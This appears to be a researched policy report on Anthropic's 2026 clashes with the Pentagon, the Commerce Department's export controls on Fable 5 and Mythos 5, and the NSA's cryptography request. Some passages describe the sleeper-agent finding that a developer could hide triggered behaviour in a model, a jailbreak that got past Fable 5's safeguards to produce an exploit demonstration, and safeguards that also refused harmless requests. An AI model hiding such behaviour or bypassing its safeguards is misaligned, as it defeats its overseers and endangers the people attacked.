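A company has 60 days to challenge a FASCSA exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). No other court can hear that challenge, but section 3252 does not give the D.C. Circuit the same exclusive jurisdiction. Anthropic therefore filed in both Washington and San Francisco on March 9. The San Francisco case also challenged Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

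### Judge Lin's rulings in San Francisco

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the ban, the order to contractors and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. It had also given the company no chance to respond and had skipped safeguards that Congress required, including a search for less intrusive measures. Semafor noted that the Pentagon still did not have to use Claude and could find other suppliers.

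Lin's final judgment on August 27 rested on the government's full record, which she called "slim". In his risk assessment, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it could do neither, because it can't access or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Any new version has to pass tests by the department and its cloud providers.

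The government produced no evidence against this and changed its argument, now saying that Anthropic might hide unwanted behavior in a future model before delivering it. The "sleeper agent" experiments showed that this is possible, but the risk applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned anything like this.

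The government considered Anthropic a special case because it no longer trusted the company. Michael had attributed this partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin treated his words as direct evidence of retaliation. She also ruled that Anthropic had a right to be heard before losing access to federal work, that it did not fit section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the department's decision was arbitrary. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded presidential authority and some claims against particular agencies.

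### The D.C. Circuit's rulings in Washington

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 three judges refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they accepted Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed it against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The United States had been bombing Iran, reportedly with Claude's help.

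The department reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on June 3. Anthropic responded with a second petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court combined it with the first.

On September 25 the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that FASCSA targets hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier must have bad intentions to count as a risk. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao disagreed, reading "manipulate" as skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, neither of which requires malice. They judged the risk by "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

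Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", not openly stated contract terms. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable. Software licenses typically contain many restrictions. The department must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but judges who defer to it on national security might not examine those findings closely.

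### Refusal or speech?

The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) presents Katsas's reasoning at length. He noted that the department kept buying from Anthropic even though the company had argued for limits on military AI since its founding, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The department acted only after Anthropic's final refusal. Katsas wrote that Hegseth's complaint, despite its insults, was about a contract.

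Lin interpreted the same events differently. Anthropic's terms had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and the private negotiations stayed polite. Hegseth made his threat only after newspapers reported the dispute, and he carried it out the day after Amodei's public statement.

Neither the timing nor Michael's assessment settles this. That statement was both a refusal and public criticism, and Michael listed both the contract terms and the company's conduct in the press as causes of the growing risk. The best evidence of punishment is the breadth of the first orders, because a buyer worried about one clause doesn't need to stop its contractors from using Claude for their own payroll. Lin was reviewing those orders, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. A reader could therefore accept that the exclusion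 was about a contract and still think the wider boycott was meant to hurt the company.

### Where the cases stand

After Lin's August judgment, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", both at the department and for the defense industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Her judgment did not cover the FASCSA designation, so the announcement did not openly defy the court. The September ruling then confirmed that designation, which still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

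On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its supporters include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The full court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

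The Washington ruling does not affect Lin's judgment in San Francisco against the government-wide ban and the boycott, because appeals from her court go to a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal. The Ninth Circuit had already paused an appeal against the March injunction, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts disagree about retaliation, the Supreme Court would have more reason to take the case.

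### A supplier's veto and a buyer's choice

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic control. Military officers answer to an elected president and to Congress, which writes the laws, while Amodei was not elected. A commander who relies on Claude needs to know that it will be available for any lawful order. The two restrictions are also hard to apply, because it is unclear how many people an agency can track before surveillance becomes "mass", or whether a weapon is autonomous when a human approves a list of targets but not each strike. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which would be a serious weakness in a fast-moving battle.

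Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. That complaint is much weaker, because Michael did not identify anything the company did to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

Anthropic responds that a company may decide what it sells and on what terms, and that the customer can go elsewhere. Anthropic also knows its product's faults better than the customer does. Ordinary defense contracting partly supports this argument. The government usually buys commercial software under the same license as other customers, as long as the license is consistent with federal law. Manufacturers often keep the technical data needed to repair their equipment, even when the armed forces complain. Companies can also decline military work altogether, as Google did when it let its Project Maven contract lapse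 after staff protests.

But makers of conventional weapons do not normally control how the military uses them. An aircraft manufacturer tells the air force how fast a plane can safely fly, but a pilot may exceed that limit in an emergency. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons resembles such a safety limit, except that the customer could not override it. Its objection to surveillance is harder to present as engineering advice, because it is a judgment about what the government should be allowed to do to its citizens.

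SpaceX is a closer precedent. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink satellite coverage for an attack on Russian ships near Crimea. The following year the secretary of the Air Force responded that contracts for commercial systems would need to guarantee that those systems would be available in war, and the Pentagon kept buying from SpaceX.

A buyer would normally deal with unwelcome terms by negotiating, letting the contract run out or choosing a competitor. The government can also end most contracts early for its own convenience. It can debar a company it considers too irresponsible to work with, but it must give the company notice and a chance to respond, and federal rules forbid debarment as punishment. Standard federal contracts also offer a model for compromise, since they usually require a contractor to keep working during a dispute and argue about it afterwards.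 Applied to Claude, such a clause would have let the military act on its own interpretation of the agreement during an operation and left a court to decide later whether the military had broken it.

So the Pentagon has a strong case for insisting on lawful use and for leaving a supplier that will not agree. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked. Its case for treating the supplier as a security threat is weaker, and nothing in ordinary contracting supports ordering unrelated companies to stop doing business with that supplier.

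### Too important to lose and too dangerous to use

Within one week, Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude and then excluded the company as a supply-chain risk, but he kept Claude on military networks for up to six months. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump's announcement.

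The government's dealings with Anthropic over the Mythos model made its position look even stranger. In April Anthropic briefed officials on the model, and Amodei discussed possible cooperation with the White House. The NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it, according to news reports cited in Lin's judgment. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose secretary had signed the designation a month earlier.

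Whether this is a contradiction depends on which danger the Pentagon had in mind. If it feared that Anthropic would sabotage its software, it would not want to force the company to deliver more of it, or to give the NSA a new model. Lin was right to treat this conduct as evidence against the sabotage theory. But the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that a government lawyer was still defending that theory at a hearing in March.

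The other danger is dependence, in Ding and Dafoe's sense, on a supplier who may refuse a particular use. This danger grows as the product becomes more useful. A government could remove it by taking away the supplier's right to refuse or by doing without the supplier, so the two threats make sense as alternatives. The phase-out period also makes sense, because an army cannot replace a tool immediately. Even the NSA's reported use of Mythos is defensible if the agency was looking for software flaws, a task neither restriction affected. The majority in Washington accepted a version of this argument. Dependence explains the government's conduct better than sabotage does, but it also makes the designation look like a bargaining tool, since Anthropic could have removed the risk at any time by signing.

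### Lost contracts and nervous customers

The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but the direct loss was modest for a company of Anthropic's size, because the $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic was far more worried about losing business from other customers. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the agreement's annual value.

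Some of the damage occurred before Lin's injunction. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defense.

The billions were Anthropic's own forecast, made while it was asking a court for help, and the injunction kept most of the measures from taking full effect. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. Nobody has separated the dispute's effect on revenue from the effects of new models and the June export directive, which took two of those models offline. Any customers Anthropic won by standing up to the Pentagon are also hard to count.

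OpenAI gained a classified contract, and other AI companies learned what might happen to them if they refused the Pentagon. In a brief to Lin's court, trade associations wrote that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. The September ruling revived the pressure on Anthropic's customers. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The FASCSA designation does not require contractors to stop using Claude for purely private work, but a company that uses Claude throughout its business may find it cheaper to drop it than to prove that it wasn't used in anything sold to the Pentagon.

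## Claude Mythos, Fable 5 and the 18-day export directive

On April 7, 2026, while fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in court, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It would not offer the model for general sale because it considered the model's hacking skill too dangerous for wide release. In June it launched two successors, Mythos 5 for chosen organizations and Fable 5 for everyone. Three days later the Commerce Department put export controls on both models, and Anthropic switched them off for customers worldwide.

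### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic set up a program to give organizations access to Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in their own code before attackers had a model of similar strength. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

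By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. It estimated that a major attack on most of these organizations could affect over 100 million people.

A private company was therefore deciding who would get a security advantage, and in what order. When a member fixed widely used software such as Linux, everyone who used it became safer. But a hospital or bank outside the program could not run Mythos on its own systems. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defense think tank RUSI, asks who sets such tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what an excluded organization can do about it.

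Anthropic had a good reason to limit the initial release, since a public one would have helped attackers before defenders had fixed any vulnerabilities. The Cairo Review argues, however, that by withholding the model Anthropic conceded the main premise of state control, that some AI abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

The government had some influence over the membership. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials approved a list of 111 additional organizations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Other news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for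 linking it with China. The Washington Post reported that the affair damaged security officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable went on sale.

### How good Mythos is at hacking

An attacker has to find a software flaw and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on each skill separately.

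The evidence on exploits is strong. On Epoch AI's index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

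Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

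At a hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of models before release. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* describes how social media users then took the remark out of context.

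A US official later confirmed part of the story (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The official was describing a red-team exercise, in which friendly testers play the attacker, not an outside breach (Constantin, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, 2026). The NSA declined to comment. The claims of "almost all" and "hours" therefore rest on a senator's secondhand account, and finding vulnerabilities in a system is a lesser achievement than breaking into it.

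### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed an executive order on models of this kind nine days before Warner spoke. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

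The order applies to "covered frontier models", which it defines by their cybersecurity capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not be covered. Agencies must develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count. A developer can ask the government about its own model, but the public cannot see the threshold. California's law instead uses published figures for computing power and revenue, which anyone can check.

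A developer may then volunteer to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The government would see the model before any outside company does, and possibly well before the public. Officials would also help choose the partners. If Anthropic had followed this procedure with Mythos Preview, the government could have had the model in March and helped choose the original Glasswing partners.

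In return, the order provides for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but agencies and developers have to work out what those requirements mean. The terms on use could matter most, because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The order does not state whether an agency may use a model for such operations during the 30 days.

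Other provisions concern who benefits. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Department of Homeland Security is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A program for the world's most important software would probably reach such organizations last.

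The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That sentence limits only what the section authorizes. Another section preserves government departments' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department already had the power to license exports. The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, so it did not have to exist when Anthropic launched Fable a week after the order.

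### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that no developer it knew of had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. It was able to release Fable 5 partly because it accepted less precise safeguards, which also refused many harmless requests.

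Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that the hacking skills of all frontier models worried him, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources at Amazon. A source quoted by Politico said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, and Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so it had a good deal to lose from a shutdown.

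Accounts of the next day conflict. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which retells Politico's reporting, describes senior officials trying for about 24 hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came on Friday with no earlier sign of concern, and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic did not withdraw the model in either account.

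Anthropic received the formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The company would need a license "until further notice" before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

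Anthropic could still serve Americans under the letter, but because export rules can also apply to foreigners inside the United States, it would have had to know each customer's nationality. An internet address may show where a customer is, but not their nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that, to be sure of complying, the company had to disable the models for everyone. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

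### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a license, effective immediately. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited.

One provision regulates exports for military-intelligence use by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's letter covered citizens of every foreign country, allies included, and did not explain what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. The other, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits a new AI model better, but the government still has to show that someone exported the model.

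Under the rules, a deemed export is a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. A Fable customer receives answers but never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

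The government could respond that a foreign lab can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to release. This is doubtful, according to the Harvard essay, because the rules do not treat finished software as a deemed export even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. A better argument for the government, from Rozenshtein's (2026) *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that an answer containing the information needed to build a hacking tool might itself be controlled technology. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers.

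Rozenshtein still considered the legal framework plausible, which he did not say of the Pentagon's designation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, which used Anthropic's models, sued the government on June 23, arguing that no act of Congress gave the department this power.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

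Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restriction. Trump adviser David Sacks gave the fullest explanation in a post on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a way around the safeguards on a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Anthropic had described Fable's underlying abilities as dangerous, so officials had reason to worry about any weakness in the safeguards.

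Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers lost very little when Fable went offline. Anthropic's first statement had understated the finding by mentioning only minor, previously known flaws and leaving out the exploit.

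Some outside experts supported the company. The Decoder reported that Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the response wildly disproportionate. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the order, writing that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". That assessment helped Anthropic's case but contradicted its marketing claim that Mythos 5 does such work better than any other model.

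The jailbreak also cannot explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had given that model to vetted partners for security work, so they had no need to get around Fable's safeguards. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) offers one possible explanation. It cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

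A source told Axios that officials were annoyed by Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" about the release. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. The motive may have been retaliation, a real fear of Chinese access, or both, and the evidence that would settle the question is not public.

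Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, but neither Amazon's report nor any government test of the jailbreak has become public. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including who had evaluated Fable, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade the department to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic would have needed an answer to that last question to know what to fix.

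### How service returned

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could get past, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods.

On June 26 Lutnick relaxed the control on Mythos 5. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed "certain trusted partners" to use it, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable became publicly available again on July 1.

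By then Anthropic had added a program that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's technical experts thought highly of the safeguards that the department had just treated as a danger to the nation.

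Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for official research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the controls were lifted after these commitments. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, and that word could cover much more than a repair.

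The June 2 order had called early access voluntary, but a developer that had seen two of a competitor's models become unavailable might reasonably doubt that. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic still keeps its Mythos line off the general market. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted security defenders and life scientists can use the current version.

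### Rasser's case for intermediate measures

Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, argues that the government had no measured way to respond in June. He wants Congress to create an independent agency that would choose remedies proportionate to the problem.

| What the agency finds | What it could order |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring |
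| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Release on conditions, with narrower access and more record-keeping |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required repair |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

By Anthropic's account, Fable belonged in the first row and could have stayed online during the repair. By Sacks's account, it belonged in the third, and the government could have temporarily limited it to known customers. Rasser's agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim. It could then issue a temporary order, but would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. Courts could review the order, and it would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

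Waiting 72 hours carries a risk, because nobody can recall an exploit once an attacker has it. Officials had a fair argument for pausing Fable over a weekend, since they had just heard of a jailbreak from a company as experienced as Amazon and could not yet judge its extent. That argument weakened with each day they could test the model themselves, and it never justified an open-ended license requirement on Mythos 5.

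The measure was also poorly suited to its purpose. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones, so even if Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, part of the danger would have remained. The government had also taken a milder approach before. When it was worried about one telecommunications company, it asked Anthropic to cut that company off, and Anthropic apparently did.

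Critics of Rasser's plan expect such an agency to fall under the control of the industry or the president. He replies that the existing system is worse, because a private report from one company to a cabinet secretary set off the shutdown without any independent check. Resources may be a harder problem. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, while by one estimate a properly equipped center would cost $84 million a year. A team that small would struggle to test a jailbreak in three days unless it already knew the model well.

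Despite their quarrel, Anthropic and the administration had some common ground on the principle. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

### Customers and allies

Fable had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working, so most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. Legion LegalTech nevertheless told the court that losing access was eroding its viability. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic affairs, argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer networks. They lost Mythos 5 but presumably kept Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Epoch AI rates Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos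 Preview.

The greater harm to foreign customers was the loss of confidence. An American company could at least lobby Congress or sue. Allied governments learned that Washington could cut off their hospitals and banks from an American model in an evening, without consulting them. The order made no exception for Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. American officials once worried about depending on Japanese memory chips, and Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic now applies to countries that buy American AI.

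European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France on June 17. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive. Amodei urged the group to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation, but governments already had plans to depend less on the United States. The European Commission had just proposed a technological sovereignty package that includes support for European AI tools and computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced they would help design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Such projects take longer than two weeks to prepare, so the shutdown can't have prompted them, but it gave their supporters a convincing example of the risk of depending on the United States.

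Lawfare reported that the Japanese AI lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Both companies had products to sell, but Palantir's advice is sound on one point, because no government can remotely switch off a model that a customer has downloaded and runs on its own computers.

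Many of the strongest models of that kind are Chinese. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI program builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. An order meant to keep American technology from adversaries may have helped Chinese developers find customers. RUSI also doubts that national models will bring full independence. A country that replaces Claude with Qwen still relies on a foreign developer for the next version.

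American companies can offer these customers only limited reassurance. Microsoft has promised European governments that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services there. Anthropic took its models offline less than five hours after receiving Lutnick's letter, and a lawsuit would have helped its foreign customers only if a judge had suspended the order that evening.

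## The NSA's request that labs pause code-breaking research

The June directive restricted who could use two finished models. In the fall of 2026, according to anonymous sources, the NSA asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop internal research on using AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed that they found such weaknesses and told the government, but no company has publicly confirmed the NSA's request.

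### What a code-breaker could read

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memorandum to federal agencies, notes that Americans rely on encryption to start their cars, pay for groceries and message their friends.

One widely used method, RSA, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. The owner of a key picks two primes, p and q, keeps them secret, and publishes their product n together with another number, e. Anyone can then encrypt a message m, written as a number, by calculating

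c = m^e mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The owner recovers the message by calculating c^d mod n. The number d is easy to find for anyone who knows p and q. With the tiny primes 61 and 53, n is 3,233. If e is 17, the message 65 becomes 2,790, and a d of 2,753 turns it back into 65.

Factoring 3,233 into 61 and 53 is easy, but a typical n used in practice has 617 digits. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of one processor core running for about 2,700 years. Nobody has proved that factoring has to be this hard, so a much faster method may exist. A software flaw usually affects one product, and its maker can repair it, but a faster factoring method would affect every product that uses RSA. It would also let spies read encrypted messages they recorded years ago.

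The NSA protects American secrets and reads those of other countries, so a weakness in a shared encryption algorithm is both a danger and an opportunity for it. If an American bank and a foreign army use the same algorithm, a public warning to the bank also warns the army. The agency therefore has strong reasons to learn of a weakness first and to influence who hears about it next.

For decades, many of the people most likely to find a way to break a code worked for the NSA. Castro (2026) writes in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the best code breakers are increasingly AI systems from Silicon Valley. Castro works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help fund.

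### From private reports to a public denial

On December 6, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described months of secret talks between the labs and the government. Reuters added details the same day, citing two people familiar with the matter, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The table separates the parties' public statements from claims based on unnamed sources.

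| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From summer | Labs tell the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress | Axios, without naming a source; Anthropic and OpenAI later confirmed reporting weaknesses |
| Fall | The government asks the labs to pause | Unnamed sources |
| October | Anthropic puts the work on hold | One unnamed source |
| November | Google's work comes to a near standstill | Two unnamed sources |
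| No exact date | OpenAI pauses | Unnamed sources |
| December 2 | The NSA urges a faster change of encryption | Public statement |
| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic describe their findings | Public statement |
| December 8 | The NSA denies slowing AI | Public statement |

VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. In a more cautious joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" and said they saw no immediate threat to the public. Both accounts can be true, since an attack could need a million times less computation with a new method and still be impractical.

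The companies did not name the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, had received a private briefing. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family of public-key methods (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

The New York Times reported a request somewhat narrower than a complete halt. The NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei could not tell whether every lab had complied, while Reuters' sources said that all three had. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that The Information, the Times, Axios and Reuters each published part of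 the story within a week. Four newsrooms are unlikely to have been misled in the same way, although they may have shared some sources.

On November 30, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, a different branch of the subject, although its code-breaking research had reportedly been on hold for weeks. Either the company had finished that work before the pause or the pause did not cover it. The Financial Times reported that unpublished findings, not these papers, had prompted the NSA's warning.

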